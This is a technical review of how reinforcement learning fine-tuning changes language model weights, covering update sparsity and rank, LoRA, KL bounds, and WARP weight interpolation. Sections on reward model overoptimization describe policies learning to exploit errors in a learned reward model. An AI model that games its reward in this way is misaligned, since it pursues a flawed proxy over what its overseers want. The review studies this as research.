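| Principal | 50% | 53.8 | 55.4 |
| Non-principal | 50% | 55.4 | 56.9 |
| Small | 59% | 56.7 | 57.8 |
| Non-principal or small | 74% | 56.2 | 58.4 |
| Random | 74% | 55.3 | 56.9 |

Training only the principal weights gave the lowest score at both points. It also moved the outputs away from the starting model's more slowly, as measured by KL divergence. The run with the combined mask followed the full run's KL curve most closely. Zhu and colleagues take this to confirm that reinforcement learning works mainly through non-principal weights.

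The advantage over a random choice is less certain. After 500 steps, the combined mask beat the random one by 1.5 points on average, but nearly all of that came from AIME 2024 (40.3 against 34.7), a contest of only 30 problems. The two masks were within half a point of each other on the other three benchmarks. After 320 steps, the combined mask led by 0.9 points, with very little of the lead coming from AIME 2024. Without repeated runs, it's hard to say how much of either lead is luck. The random mask came within about two points of full training, so training a large share of the weights will work reasonably well however one picks them.

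Rounding could also account for part of the principal mask's poor result. Principal weights tend to be large, so many of their updates may have been too small to change the stored values for much of the training, which would slow both the change in outputs and the gain in accuracy. The mask that selected small weights did well with fewer weights than the random mask. Repeating the comparison with 32-bit weights throughout would show whether training principal weights is inherently less effective or whether rounding only slowed it.

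### Why nearly every update has full rank

A mask limits which entries of a matrix can change, while LoRA limits the rank of the update. LoRA with a rank of one can match full training in reinforcement learning, even though updates made without that limit can have nearly full rank. Mukherjee and colleagues calculated the exact rank of the updates in four models, averaged over their weight matrices. It was 99.8% of the maximum for a Tülu DPO model, 99.5% for a PRIME model, 99.4% for DeepSeekMath's GRPO model and 99.2% for a Llama-3 KTO model. They conclude that reinforcement learning updates aren't confined to a low-rank subspace as LoRA's are.

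The conflict comes from the choice of measure. Tiny errors can raise the exact rank, and rounding produces them in almost every entry. Even a rank-one LoRA update would appear to have nearly full rank after adding it to bf16 weights, saving the result and subtracting the original weights.

A single direction can still dominate an update when the rounding errors are as large as the intended changes. Suppose an update adds the same amount d to every entry of a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns. The update has rank 1, and its only non-zero singular value is 4,096d. If each entry also gets an independent rounding error of typical size d, as happens when a movement stays within its rounding cell, the exact rank rises to 4,096. But the largest singular value of the errors is only about 2d√4,096, or 128d, so the intended direction is still about 32 times stronger than any direction the errors add.

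Effective rank can also mislead, depending on the cut-off. In this example, errors spread thinly over thousands of directions make up half of the update's sum of squares, so reaching 99% of the total takes about 2,900 directions. That number makes the update look complicated, although a single direction contains the whole intended change. It is more useful to look for singular values much larger than the rest, or to test what the model can do with only a few of the update's directions.

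### Training with a rank of one

LoRA tests the second of these possibilities from the start of training. It writes each update as a product BA of a tall matrix B and a wide matrix A. The update's rank can be no higher than the number of columns in B, which equals the number of rows in A. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) reports reinforcement learning experiments with Llama-3.1-8B on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and GSM8K. Full training and each LoRA rank were run at a range of learning rates, so that a poor setting would not put either method at a disadvantage. Even at rank one, LoRA matched the peak accuracy of full training within the noise of the runs, and so achieved essentially all of the gain.

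A larger experiment with Qwen3-8B on DeepMath, a bigger and harder set of problems, had the same result. With the best learning rate for each, LoRA runs of different ranks and the full fine-tuning run improved almost identically and scored similarly on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025. The models also developed the same behaviors, such as checking their own work and backtracking from mistakes. *Tina* reports that applying LoRA to a 1.5-billion-parameter model can also produce reasoning models competitive with ones trained by updating all the weights.

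A rank-one LoRA is less restrictive than its name suggests, because the limit applies to each weight matrix separately. Llama-3.1-8B has 224 of these matrices in its layers, which gives a rank-one LoRA about 3 million trainable parameters. Each matrix gets its own direction, which can rotate during training. Results also depend on which matrices receive an adapter. Thinking Machines Lab found that LoRA on the attention layers alone did worse than LoRA on the feed-forward layers, which contain most of the weights. In a test of supervised training, this held even when the attention adapters had slightly more parameters (0.25 billion against 0.24 billion). Attention-only LoRA also lagged in reinforcement learning on MATH.

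Thinking Machines Lab expected the rank-one result because the reward provides little information. A reward that only marks an answer right or wrong supplies at most one bit. The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 answers each, so its rewards supplied at most about 320,000 bits, roughly a tenth of the number of parameters in the rank-one adapter. DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained on about 5.3 million answers, and Thinking Machines Lab predicts that a low-rank LoRA could reproduce its results. In supervised training, where every token of the answer provides information, low-rank adapters kept pace with full training at first and then fell behind at a point that depended on their rank.

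The argument explains why the adapter has enough capacity, but it doesn't guarantee that a low-rank update will work. For example, multiplying a matrix by 1.01 takes very little information to describe, but the resulting update has the same rank as the matrix. An experiment was still needed to test whether the changes required to learn from mathematics rewards fit within a rank of one.

Limiting the rank of the update may also limit how far the outputs change. Rottman, Tonin and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Low-Rank Adapters and Policy Stability in GRPO Fine-Tuning*, trained several models with 1 to 3 billion parameters on reasoning tasks. LoRA kept its accuracy when they removed the KL penalty, and the policy diverged further from the starting model at higher ranks. The runs were short, and removing a weak penalty often makes little difference even when all the weights are trained.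 The relation with rank is more interesting because it suggests that the shape of the allowed update can limit the policy's divergence without a penalty. Showing that rank itself is responsible would require comparing updates of different rank but equal norm.

### Cutting down a finished update

LoRA experiments show what a model can learn when its updates are restricted, but full training may find a different solution. *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models* instead removes part of the update after full training. The researchers took models with 7 to 32 billion parameters that had been trained with unrestricted reinforcement learning, including PPO, GRPO and DAPO. They split the update to each matrix into its singular directions, kept only the strongest, and added it back to the starting model. On mostly mathematical benchmarks, the resulting models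 averaged 99.17% of the fully trained models' accuracy.

The paper's abstract describes this as more than 99% of the performance gains, but the figure is a ratio of accuracies, so it includes the accuracy the model started with. A Qwen3-8B model scored 70.25% on the MATH benchmark after only 10% of its DAPO run and 80.95% at the end, so its ratio was already 87% at the earlier point. In that run, a ratio of 99.17% would mean scoring 0.67 points below the finished model. This is about 6% of the gain from the last nine tenths of training, so a rank-one update with that ratio would still have recovered most of the gain.

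Before adding the remaining direction back, the researchers also scaled it up until it had the same norm as the whole original update. If the strongest direction contained a quarter of the update's sum of squares, for instance, this would double its norm. When they varied the scale, accuracy rose quickly and peaked at about 70% of the full norm. The strongest direction may therefore need amplifying before it can replace the rest, and we can't tell from the headline result how well the model would do if one only deleted everything else.

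Several other directions with large singular values also improved reasoning substantially when tested one at a time, though less than the strongest did. Because these improvements overlap, the success of one direction doesn't mean that the full model gets all its ability from it. Different directions may each be able to trigger much the same change in behaviour. In one geometry problem, the starting model began with a textbook phrase and reached the wrong area. The fully trained model and a model with a rank-one update both opened with "Alright, I have this geometry problem in front of me", and both gave the right answer. A single strong direction could plausibly cause this kind of shift in how a model first approaches a problem.

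Models tuned by SFT or distillation needed many more directions to recover their gains, which makes it less likely that truncation works for every update. The rank-one model fell slightly behind the full one early in reinforcement learning but caught up later. The researchers attribute this to gradients that point in scattered directions at first and then settle. They also predict later weights by extending the path of the strongest direction.

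### Adapters that start from the principal directions

To see which directions work best for a low-rank update, Zhu and colleagues compared ordinary LoRA with a variant called PiSSA. PiSSA initializes its trainable part with the strongest singular directions of the weight matrix and freezes the remainder. Ordinary LoRA starts with an update of zero, so it has no built-in preference for those directions.

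Zhu and colleagues compared PiSSA with LoRA by training R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B on DeepMath problems for 200 steps, using ranks of 8, 32 and 64 and learning rates of 0.00001, 0.00005 and 0.0001. They repeated the comparison on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct at rank 64. PiSSA had no clear advantage in accuracy on either model, and at the higher learning rates its runs often collapsed while LoRA's remained more stable. Zhu and colleagues had predicted this because they believe that reinforcement learning avoids principal directions and that forcing updates into those directions, as PiSSA does, makes training brittle. Thinking Machines Lab only lists PiSSA's performance among its open questions, but Zhu and colleagues say the lab expected PiSSA to bring further gains, and they present their result as a correction.

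The collapse has another possible explanation. In LoRA, B starts at zero, so changes to A have almost no effect at first. In PiSSA both matrices start with sizable entries, because together they must reproduce the strongest part of the original weights. When B changes by ΔB and A by ΔA, the product changes by

ΔB·A + B·ΔA + ΔB·ΔA

and at the start of a LoRA run, the B·ΔA term is zero. With Adam, the same learning rate can therefore move a PiSSA matrix considerably further. A fair test of direction would match the size of the resulting updates. As it stands, the experiment shows that PiSSA isn't a better default for reinforcement learning, but not that its choice of directions is what makes it unstable.

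### What "low-rank" can mean

These experiments give different amounts of support to the claims that a low-rank update is enough for reinforcement learning, that full training produces a low-rank update, and that the useful part of a full update is low-rank. The rank-one LoRA runs are direct evidence that a low-rank update is enough for mathematics. They covered more than one model family, and the comparison with full training treated learning rates carefully.

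Whether full training produces a low-rank update is much less clear. The exact ranks show that the update isn't strictly low-rank. *On Predictability* describes the updates as approximately low-rank and found that the strongest direction makes up a larger share of the update's norm in reinforcement learning than in SFT or distillation. That share could still be modest, however, and rounding spreads some of the norm over weak directions in any bf16 checkpoint. LoRA's success doesn't show that full training produces a low-rank update, because a model trained without LoRA's rank limit could reach the same accuracy by changing many directions slightly.

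The truncation experiments are the best evidence that the useful part of the update is low-rank. The rest could still be large and spread across many directions, as long as the model performs well without it. But the experiments measured performance on benchmarks that were nearly all mathematical. The discarded directions might affect the model's tone, its knowledge of other subjects or its willingness to refuse a request, and these tests would not detect it.

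### How much of this applies to preference tuning

There is far less evidence for preference tuning. The DPO run in which Mukherjee and colleagues retrained only the changed weights counts as evidence, but they tested the model on exam questions, not on whether people liked its answers. The exact ranks of the DPO and KTO updates are weak evidence, for the reasons above. The singular values of Zhu and colleagues' DPO and SimPO models barely changed, but this doesn't establish the rank of the updates, since a small update can be spread over every direction.

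Mukherjee and colleagues cite *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Sidahmed, Phatale and colleagues, 2024) among studies in which LoRA performed competitively with much less computation. These results give some support to the idea that a low-rank update is enough, but they don't show what full RLHF does when nothing restricts the update.

The information argument also applies fairly well to RLHF with a reward model. The reward is a continuous number, so it can supply more than one bit per answer, but not vastly more. If training could distinguish 1,000 levels of reward, each answer would supply about 10 bits, and a run the size of the MATH experiment would supply 3.2 million bits. That is close to the number of parameters in the rank-one adapter, and Thinking Machines Lab cites earlier work in which networks stored about two bits per parameter. PPO's estimates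 of how much each token contributed could raise the number of bits.

DPO is harder to fit into this account. Thinking Machines Lab says its estimate may apply only to policy-gradient methods, where the model writes the answers and the reward is the only new information. DPO pushes the model towards and away from particular texts, which another model or a person may have written, so the model can learn their wording as well as the preference between them. That makes DPO more like SFT, whose updates needed more directions. A DPO update trained on another model's answers could therefore have a higher useful rank than a PPO update, even with the same starting model and preferences. A direct test would be to truncate both updates in the same way and have people or a reward model compare the results.

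## From a limit on outputs to a limit on weights

The argument that a KL penalty keeps the weights near their starting values is mostly theoretical. To turn a limit on outputs into a limit on weights, we need to know how much the outputs change when the weights change.

### Why a small update costs so little KL

Add a small update Δ to a model with weights θ. The log-probability of any given answer then changes by about

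Δᵀs + ½ΔᵀHΔ

where s lists the rate at which the log-probability changes with each weight, and H is the matrix of second derivatives. The KL divergence is the average of this change over answers from the updated model.

Over answers from the original model, the average of s is zero, because probabilities add up to one and some answers can gain only if others lose. The average of H is −F, where the Fisher matrix F is the average of ssᵀ. But the updated model produces the answers that gained probability more often, by a factor of about 1 + Δᵀs. That raises the average of the first term from zero to ΔᵀFΔ. The second term takes half of this back, which leaves the formula that Shiromani uses:

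KL(π_θ+Δ ‖ π_θ) ≈ ½ · ΔᵀFΔ

For a unit vector u, uᵀFu is the average squared change in an answer's log-probability per unit moved along u. This is the curvature in that direction, and it is zero if moving that way changes no probabilities.

For example, a model with one weight, w, might answer "yes" with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−w)), the sigmoid of w. The Fisher information is then p(1 − p). At w = 0 it is 0.25, so moving w by 0.1 produces a KL divergence of about 0.00125 nats. At w = 5 the probability of "yes" is 99.3%, the Fisher information is 0.0066, and the same move produces about a fortieth as much divergence.

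*When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?* (2026) calls this expansion standard in information geometry and applies it to errors in a network's internal activations. A large error in insensitive directions can do less damage than a small error in sensitive ones, and the same is true of changes to weights.

### The bound and its conditions

Suppose that a training step changes the outputs by at most K in KL, and that the curvature is at least μ in every direction the step can take. Then ½μ‖Δ‖² is no larger than ½ΔᵀFΔ, which is roughly K at most, so

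‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ)

Zhu and colleagues prove this with a correction factor that approaches 1 as K shrinks. Here ‖Δ‖ is the length of the whole update, so no single weight matrix can change by more than ‖Δ‖ in Frobenius norm.

The proof requires the log-probabilities to be smooth enough that the neglected terms shrink with the cube of the step size. It also requires K to be below a threshold proportional to μ³, so if the curvature is a tenth as large, K must be a thousand times smaller for the proof to guarantee the bound.

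The most demanding condition is that μ must be positive. It isn't positive across all directions, because large networks have many directions in which the outputs don't change. One is the rotation of the value and output matrices in Zhu and colleagues' scrambling test. LoRA adds others, because doubling B and halving A leaves their product unchanged. *Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) shows that, in a linearized model, the KL divergence depends only on the part of a low-rank update along directions that change the outputs.

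Near-flat directions weaken the bound almost as much. With K = 0.01, the bound on the update's length is 0.14 if μ is 1 but 14 if μ is 0.0001, and it grows without limit as μ approaches zero.

Zhu and colleagues avoid this by requiring positive curvature only in the directions that the update uses, which makes the bound valid but less informative. A single step Δ has only one direction, and the curvature in that direction is ΔᵀFΔ/‖Δ‖² by definition. If we set μ to that value, the bound is just the formula for KL rearranged. It adds information only if we know independently that the curvature in that direction is not tiny.

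We have reason to expect reinforcement learning to avoid the flattest directions. To first order, a small change to the weights raises expected reward by the covariance between an answer's reward and the change in its log-probability. Moving in a flat direction changes no log-probabilities, so the reward gradient has no component in that direction. Plain gradient steps would therefore never move the weights that way, but Adam can, because it rescales the gradient separately for each weight, which changes the direction of the step.

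Shiromani found that reinforcement learning updates produce 388 to 1,508 times as much KL as random changes of the same size, which suggests that curvature is high along these updates. For a given small KL, a reinforcement learning update is therefore about 20 to 39 times shorter than a random one. This fits the small norms of these updates, but the high curvature was measured and doesn't follow from the theorem.

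### From one step to a whole run

The bound covers one small step, but training takes hundreds or thousands. Suppose each of 1,000 steps has a KL of 0.0001 nats. If they all point the same way and the curvature stays constant, the total update is 1,000 times as long as one step, and its KL is a million times as large, or 100 nats. If the steps instead affect the outputs in unrelated ways, their KLs add up to 0.1 nats.

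Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, found that without a KL penalty, KL from the starting model grew roughly with the square of the number of PPO steps. Steps in a consistent direction would produce that pattern, whereas steps in random directions would make KL grow in proportion to their number. A limit on each step therefore still allows the model to drift far over a run.

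Zhu and colleagues derive their limit on each step by treating the step as an attempt to fit an ideal target, which is a reference policy reweighted by exponentials of the reward. They prove that the fitted step moves the policy approximately no further in KL than the distance from the current policy to that target. The approximation holds only when the target is close. With β = 0.05, rewards of 0 or 1 and a success rate of 10%, reweighting the current policy gives a target about 2.3 nats away, which is not close. Real optimizer steps cover only a small part of that distance, so they may still be small, but in that case much of the limit comes from the learning rate.

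### What clipping contributes when β is zero

Without a KL penalty, that target no longer exists, and Zhu and colleagues rely instead on clipping each token's probability ratio. A typical range is 0.8 to 1.2 (1 ± ε, with ε = 0.2).

*EPIC* (Li, Wu et al., 2026) shows that if every ratio stayed within that range, the KL at each token would be at most about ε²/2. For ε = 0.2 this is 0.02 nats per token, so the total over a 1,000-token answer could reach 20 nats. Even perfect clipping would therefore be a loose limit on the answer as a whole. For example, a ratio of 1.01 at every token is well inside the range, but it makes a 500-token answer about 145 times as likely.

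Clipping only removes the incentive to push the ratios further, though, so they can still leave the range. Li and colleagues give an example with two actions that each start at 50%, one better than average and the other worse. With ε = 0.2, the clipped objective becomes flat once the probabilities reach 60% and 40%, at a KL of 0.02 nats. It is still flat at 99% and 1%, where the KL is 1.6 nats, and at 99.99% and 0.01%, where it is 3.9. If momentum or gradients from other examples carry the better action's probability past 60%, nothing in this objective pulls it back.

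The ratio is also a crude measure of how much a policy has changed. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that whether clipping applies depends heavily on the probability of the sampled token. If a token's probability rises from 0.01% to 0.02%, its ratio doubles and triggers clipping, although almost no probability has moved. If a token's probability falls from 99% to 80%, its ratio is 0.81 and clipping doesn't apply, although 19 percentage points of probability have moved to other tokens.

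The lemma in Zhu and colleagues' paper assumes that clipping keeps the ratios in range, so it proves less about real runs than it appears to. In practice, clipping slows how quickly the policy changes. Gao and colleagues describe the same effect in PPO, where limiting how far the policy moves from a recent version of itself makes KL from the starting model grow much more slowly.

### Three gates

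Zhu and colleagues combine these ideas with their measurements in their Three-Gate Theory. The first gate is the KL limit on each step. The second is the geometry of the pretrained network, which they believe steers the limited step away from principal directions and toward low-curvature ones. The third is bf16 precision, which hides the smallest weight changes and makes the update look sparse.

To connect the first two gates, they divide the KL budget among weight matrices. For a change ΔW to one matrix, let δ be the KL it would cost even if the other weights adjusted to cancel its effect as far as possible. If the corresponding curvature is at least μ_W, the same reasoning as before gives ‖ΔW‖ ≤ √(2δ/μ_W). They then apply Wedin's theorem, a standard result about how singular directions respond to small changes:

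sin Θ ≤ ‖ΔW‖₂ / γ_k ≤ √(2δ/μ_W) / γ_k

Θ is the largest angle by which the subspace of the k strongest singular directions rotates, ‖ΔW‖₂ is the largest singular value of the change, and γ_k is the gap between the matrix's kth singular value and the next. If ‖ΔW‖₂ is 0.01 and the gap is 0.5, the subspace can rotate by only about one degree. If the gap is instead 0.005, the right-hand side is 2, and since a sine never exceeds 1, the theorem doesn't limit the rotation. Zhu and colleagues describe the angle as "quadratically bounded", but the inequality is linear, so halving the change halves the limit.

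These results hold for any small change to a matrix, whether it comes from reinforcement learning, SFT or random noise. They explain why a small update preserves the strongest directions, but not why reinforcement learning would change some directions rather than others.

The theory needs the second gate for that, and a KL budget alone doesn't supply it. An idealized method would favour low curvature. For a fixed KL, the update with the greatest first-order gain is proportional to F⁻¹ times the reward gradient, which divides each component of the gradient by its curvature. But the runs in question use Adam, which never computes F⁻¹, so whether ordinary training also favours low curvature is an empirical question.

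Zhu and colleagues say that measuring curvature directly takes too much computation for models that write long chains of reasoning. They use principal weights as a stand-in because the earlier work linked the damage from disturbing those weights to curvature in the training loss. This is a reasonable first approximation, but it assumes that individual matrix entries can represent curvature, which belongs to directions that may combine millions of entries. It also assumes that the damage from deliberate disturbances in the earlier tests reflects the KL curvature on the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning, though the two need not match.

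In Shiromani's results, SFT updates moved the outputs only 5 to 6 times as much as random changes did. This suggests that reinforcement learning moves in directions of higher average curvature than SFT does, the opposite of what Zhu and colleagues describe. The comparison is imperfect because the SFT updates were about a hundred times longer, and over such distances KL may no longer grow with the square of the length. Both findings could also be true if the sensitive directions lie mostly outside the principal weights, which would make principal weights a poor stand-in for curvature.

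| Part of the theory | What the mathematics establishes | What Zhu and colleagues infer |
|---|---|---|
| KL limit | A small step with limited KL is short, given positive curvature along it | Real training steps meet these conditions, even without a KL penalty |
| Pretrained geometry | A short update barely rotates subspaces that a wide gap separates from the rest | Reinforcement learning prefers low-curvature directions, away from principal weights |
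| Precision | A movement within a rounding cell leaves the stored value unchanged | The hidden movements gather in regions that reinforcement learning has little tendency to change |

The rotation test supports the claim that the starting weights determine where the visible changes fall, but it doesn't measure curvature either. The word "provably" in the paper's title fits the results on short updates much better than it fits the claim that training avoids principal directions.

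### What part of an update keeps

The same expansion makes a prediction about interpolation. Keeping a fraction η of the update replaces Δ with ηΔ, so the KL becomes

KL(η) ≈ η² · ½ΔᵀFΔ

The gain in expected reward, by contrast, grows in proportion to η. It is approximately η · GᵀΔ, where G is the gradient of expected reward at the starting weights. G is nonzero because the starting model was not already at a maximum of the reward.

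| η | KL kept | Reward gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 70% |
| 0.9 | 81% | 90% |

Under these two rules, a model at η = 0.3 would keep 30% of the reward gain with 9% of the KL, which is more than three times as much gain per nat as the fully tuned model gets. The last stage of WARP, which Ramé and colleagues call linear interpolation toward initialization (LITI), moves η from 1 to 0 to produce a series of models with different balances of reward and KL. If the rules hold, reward plotted against KL should rise steeply at first and then flatten.

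However, a training run that moved steadily in one direction would produce the same curve, and stopping it early would give the same tradeoff. The curve's shape alone therefore isn't evidence that interpolation improves on ordinary training. A fair test would compare an interpolated model with an earlier checkpoint that has the same KL.

WARP also repeats its procedure from an interpolated model. If one round brings the model close to a maximum of the reward, G becomes small, and the first-order rule is less informative about the next round.

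### The square-root law

Eliminating η from the two formulas gives the relation between reward and KL:

gain ≈ [GᵀΔ / √(½ΔᵀFΔ)] · √KL

The factor in brackets does not depend on η, so the gain is proportional to the square root of the KL. The first-order gain is a covariance between the reward and Δᵀs, so it can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. That product is σ√(ΔᵀFΔ), or σ√(2·KL), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward across the starting model's answers.

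*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) set out this argument after RLHF experiments with models from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. The reward model's score rose roughly linearly with √KL, and the lines for different model sizes were roughly parallel. The paper's explanation was that, for a small change to the policy, reward changes in proportion to the change while KL grows with its square. The KL penalty can't have contributed much to this pattern, because its coefficient was 0.001 and the KL usually stayed below 100 nats. The penalty therefore usually subtracted less than 0.1 from the score, about the difference between a 50% and a 52.5% chance that a person prefers an answer.

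The paper presents the straight line as a sign that most of RLHF stays within the range where the expansion works. It also suggests that the line might be an upper limit on the reward attainable at a given KL.

Gao and colleagues then studied what happens further out, where a model begins to exploit errors in its reward model. To avoid the cost of human ratings, they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters play the part of the human raters, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its judgments. They optimized a language model against the smaller ones and measured the true, or "gold", reward with the large one. With d = √KL, and with a and b as constants fitted separately for each method, they found

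- best-of-n sampling: gain = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: gain = d(a − b·log d)

Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. In both cases the gold reward rises to a peak and then falls.

The best-of-n formula agrees with the local argument near zero, where it reduces to a·√KL. Expanding the reward to second order would give its other term, −b·KL. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at zero, where Gao and colleagues say it probably doesn't hold. It fits the data well at larger distances, but the Fisher expansion doesn't imply it.

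Gao and colleagues also varied the KL penalty and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved in KL. A stronger penalty therefore had the same effect as stopping earlier, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to other settings. Best-of-n used far less KL than reinforcement learning for the same gain, so the square-root relation has a different slope for each method, and KL isn't a universal measure of the amount of optimization.

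The formula for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold reward and found that the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic fit in KL.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proved a version of the upper limit guessed at in the 2022 paper in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They assume that rewards across possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ and that the starting policy chooses without regard to reward. An inequality from information theory then gives gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2 for any positive t, where K is the KL budget. Setting t = √(2K)/σ minimizes the right-hand side and gives gain ≤ σ√(2K).

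They found a second limit, which depends on how much preference data went into the reward model. With M comparisons, and a fraction p of all answers relevant to a given prompt, the gain can't exceed σ√(2·log(1 + 2pM)). With 300,000 comparisons and a p of 0.001, for example, the ceiling would stop rising at about 6.4 nats of KL. In their experiments, which used a 70-billion-parameter reward model for the gold rewards, a law of this form accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation.

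These later results undermine the argument that the square-root law implies small changes. Aouad and colleagues optimized by best-of-n and by reweighting answers according to their reward, and neither method needs to change any weights. The law also holds for large changes in outputs. If rewards follow a normal distribution under the reference model, the ideal KL-penalized policy raises the average reward by σ²/β at a KL of σ²/(2β²). The gain is exactly σ√(2·KL), however large the KL becomes. Choosing the best of 1,000 answers, for example, gives a large KL of 5.9 nats and raises the average reward by about 3.2σ, close to the maximum of 3.4σ at that KL.

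We should therefore expect a straight line against √KL if training selects high-reward answers efficiently. Such a line doesn't show that the weights have stayed in the region where KL grows as η².

### When a small update changes the outputs abruptly

The expansion at the starting model describes the first part of the path toward the tuned model. For the rules in the table to hold all the way to η = 1, the second derivative of KL along the line has to stay close to its initial value, ΔᵀFΔ. So Δ must be small compared with the distance over which the curvature changes anywhere along the segment. A norm of 0.1% of the weights' size doesn't guarantee this, because a small movement in a sensitive direction can change the probabilities a lot.

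The quadratic rule can fail at the tokens that matter even when the average KL per token is small, because tuning tends to change a few tokens a great deal and the others hardly at all. For example, a KL of 20 nats over a 200-token answer averages 0.1 nats per token, which is small enough for the rule to be plausible. But if 10 of those tokens accounted for all the KL, they would average 2 nats each, which might be too large for the rule to hold.

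The rule can also fail at the very start. *Dead Directions* (2026) studies points where the Fisher information along a direction is zero but the outputs eventually change, so KL initially grows as the fourth power of the distance or higher. Suppose an output depends on the product of two weights that both start at zero. Moving each weight by t changes the product by t², so KL grows as t⁴, and applying half the update produces a sixteenth of the KL. If reward is proportional to the product, it grows as t², so the gain is proportional to √KL. The square-root law still holds because it relates two properties of the outputs, while the η rules depend on the path through the weights.

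These derivations don't use sparsity or low rank. When a dense, full-rank update shifts one probability from 50% to 60%, applying half of it keeps about half the gain and 25% of the KL, which closely matches the rules. Even an update that is sparse, low-rank and small in norm can deviate far from the rules.

For example, a matrix with 1,000 rows and columns and typical entries of size 0.1 has a norm of about 100. Suppose one entry is −0.05, and it multiplies a strong internal signal of 200 to produce a logit, the number whose sigmoid is the probability that the model answers "yes". Training changes only that entry, to 0.05. The update affects one weight in a million, has rank one, and measures 0.1% of the matrix's norm, similar to the relative sizes that Shiromani found for reinforcement learning. Yet the logit goes from −10 to 10, and a fraction η of the way from the old model to the new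 one, the probability of "yes" is sigmoid(−10 + 20η).

| η | Probability of "yes" | KL kept | η² rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.02 | 1% | 9% |
| 0.45 | 0.27 | 21% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 43% | 25% |
| 0.55 | 0.73 | 67% | 30% |
| 0.7 | 0.98 | 97% | 49% |
| 1 | 0.99995 | 100% | 100% |

Nearly half of the change in probability happens between η = 0.45 and η = 0.55. If "yes" earns a reward of 1 and "no" earns 0, keeping 30% of the update gives less than 2% of the gain in reward. The Fisher information at the starting model predicts a total KL of 0.009 nats, but the actual KL is 10 nats. The prediction is too low because the starting model is so sure of "no" that small movements barely change its probabilities, so the Fisher information there doesn't capture the steep change halfway along.

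A real policy answers many prompts, and each may have its own threshold. If the thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average reward rises almost linearly with η, even though each answer switches abruptly.

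## Interpolating tuned policies back toward their starting point

WARP (weight averaged rewarded policies) made blending the tuned model with its starting model a regular step in RLHF. Ramé and colleagues used it to train a chat model and measured how reward and KL changed along the line between the two models. We can compare their measurements with the idealized rules for keeping part of an update.

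The blending step is older than WARP. Wortsman and colleagues developed WiSE-FT for supervised fine-tuning. It interpolates between a fine-tuned model and its initialization to recover general features that fine-tuning may have damaged. Lin and colleagues later used weight averaging to reduce the alignment tax, the loss of other abilities that often accompanies RLHF, and argued that averaging gives the network more diverse features. Elastic Reset, by Noukhovitch and colleagues, restarted training from a moving average of the policy's own weights. WARP also merges several separately trained policies and starts the next round of reinforcement learning from the blended model.

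### One round of WARP

A round begins with M copies of the starting model, usually two. Each copy goes through its own reinforcement learning run, with the prompts in a different order. A KL penalty restrains each run, but its reference is a moving average of that run's weights instead of the frozen SFT model. After every training step, the average moves a small fraction μ of the way toward the current policy:

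θ_ema ← (1 − μ) · θ_ema + μ · θ

WARP then merges the trained policies. With updates δ₁ and δ₂, measured from the start of the round, and an angle Ω between them, the merged update is

δ = [sin((1 − λ)Ω) / sin Ω] · δ₁ + [sin(λΩ) / sin Ω] · δ₂

WARP combines the two policies by spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between their updates instead of a straight line. It interpolates each layer separately, with λ = 0.5 so that both policies count equally.

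The last stage, LITI, keeps a fraction η of the merged update. WARP starts the next round from the model at η = 0.3.

Ramé and colleagues tested this on Gemma 7B, an open model from Google, using conversation prompts and a large reward model. They trained it with REINFORCE, a simple algorithm that makes sampled answers more or less likely according to their reward. Each run took 9,000 steps with 128 answers per step, a learning rate of 0.000001, β = 0.1 and μ = 0.01. (One passage in the paper gives μ as 0.1, but an appendix says that all the runs with a moving reference used 0.01.)

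### A reference that follows the policy

With μ = 0.01, the starting weights make up 37% of the moving average after 100 steps, 0.7% after 500 and 0.004% after 1,000. If the policy moves at a steady rate, the reference matches the policy from about 100 steps earlier. The penalty therefore limits how fast the policy changes, but not how far it eventually moves from the starting model.

Ramé and colleagues compared this with a fixed reference and with no penalty. The rewards are negative because the reward model's scale has no natural zero.

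| Reference model | β | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | KL reached 200 after about 1,000 steps, and the run was stopped |
| SFT model | 0.01 | Reward levelled off at about −0.46 |
| SFT model | 0.1 | Reward levelled off at about −0.62 |
| Moving average | 0.1 | Best reward for a given KL overall |

At low KL, the fixed reference with β = 0.01 did as well as the moving one. It fell behind later, as the fixed penalty increasingly held the policy back. Halving μ or doubling β made the moving reference slightly better at a given KL but slowed training.

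The moving average may also help because it is itself a good model. In the runs with a fixed reference, averaging the policy's weights over time gave a model that matched or beat the policy's trade-off between reward and KL. A penalty that pulls the policy toward such an average therefore partly trains it to imitate a slightly better model.

These runs show that a KL penalty can strongly restrain a policy's outputs when a learned model provides the reward. Without the penalty, the policy quickly learned to exploit the reward model, and its KL rose far above what the penalized runs reached in the same time. In the earlier experiments on mathematics and forgetting, removing a weak penalty made little difference.

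The comparison doesn't show whether the penalty also kept the weights close to their starting values, because Ramé and colleagues don't report how far the weights moved in each setting. But the learning rate limits movement even without a penalty. A weight that moved by 0.000001 in the same direction at each of 1,000 steps would end 0.001 from its starting value, or 5% of a typical weight of 0.02. Most weights probably moved much less. A KL of 200 nats therefore doesn't require a large change in the weights.

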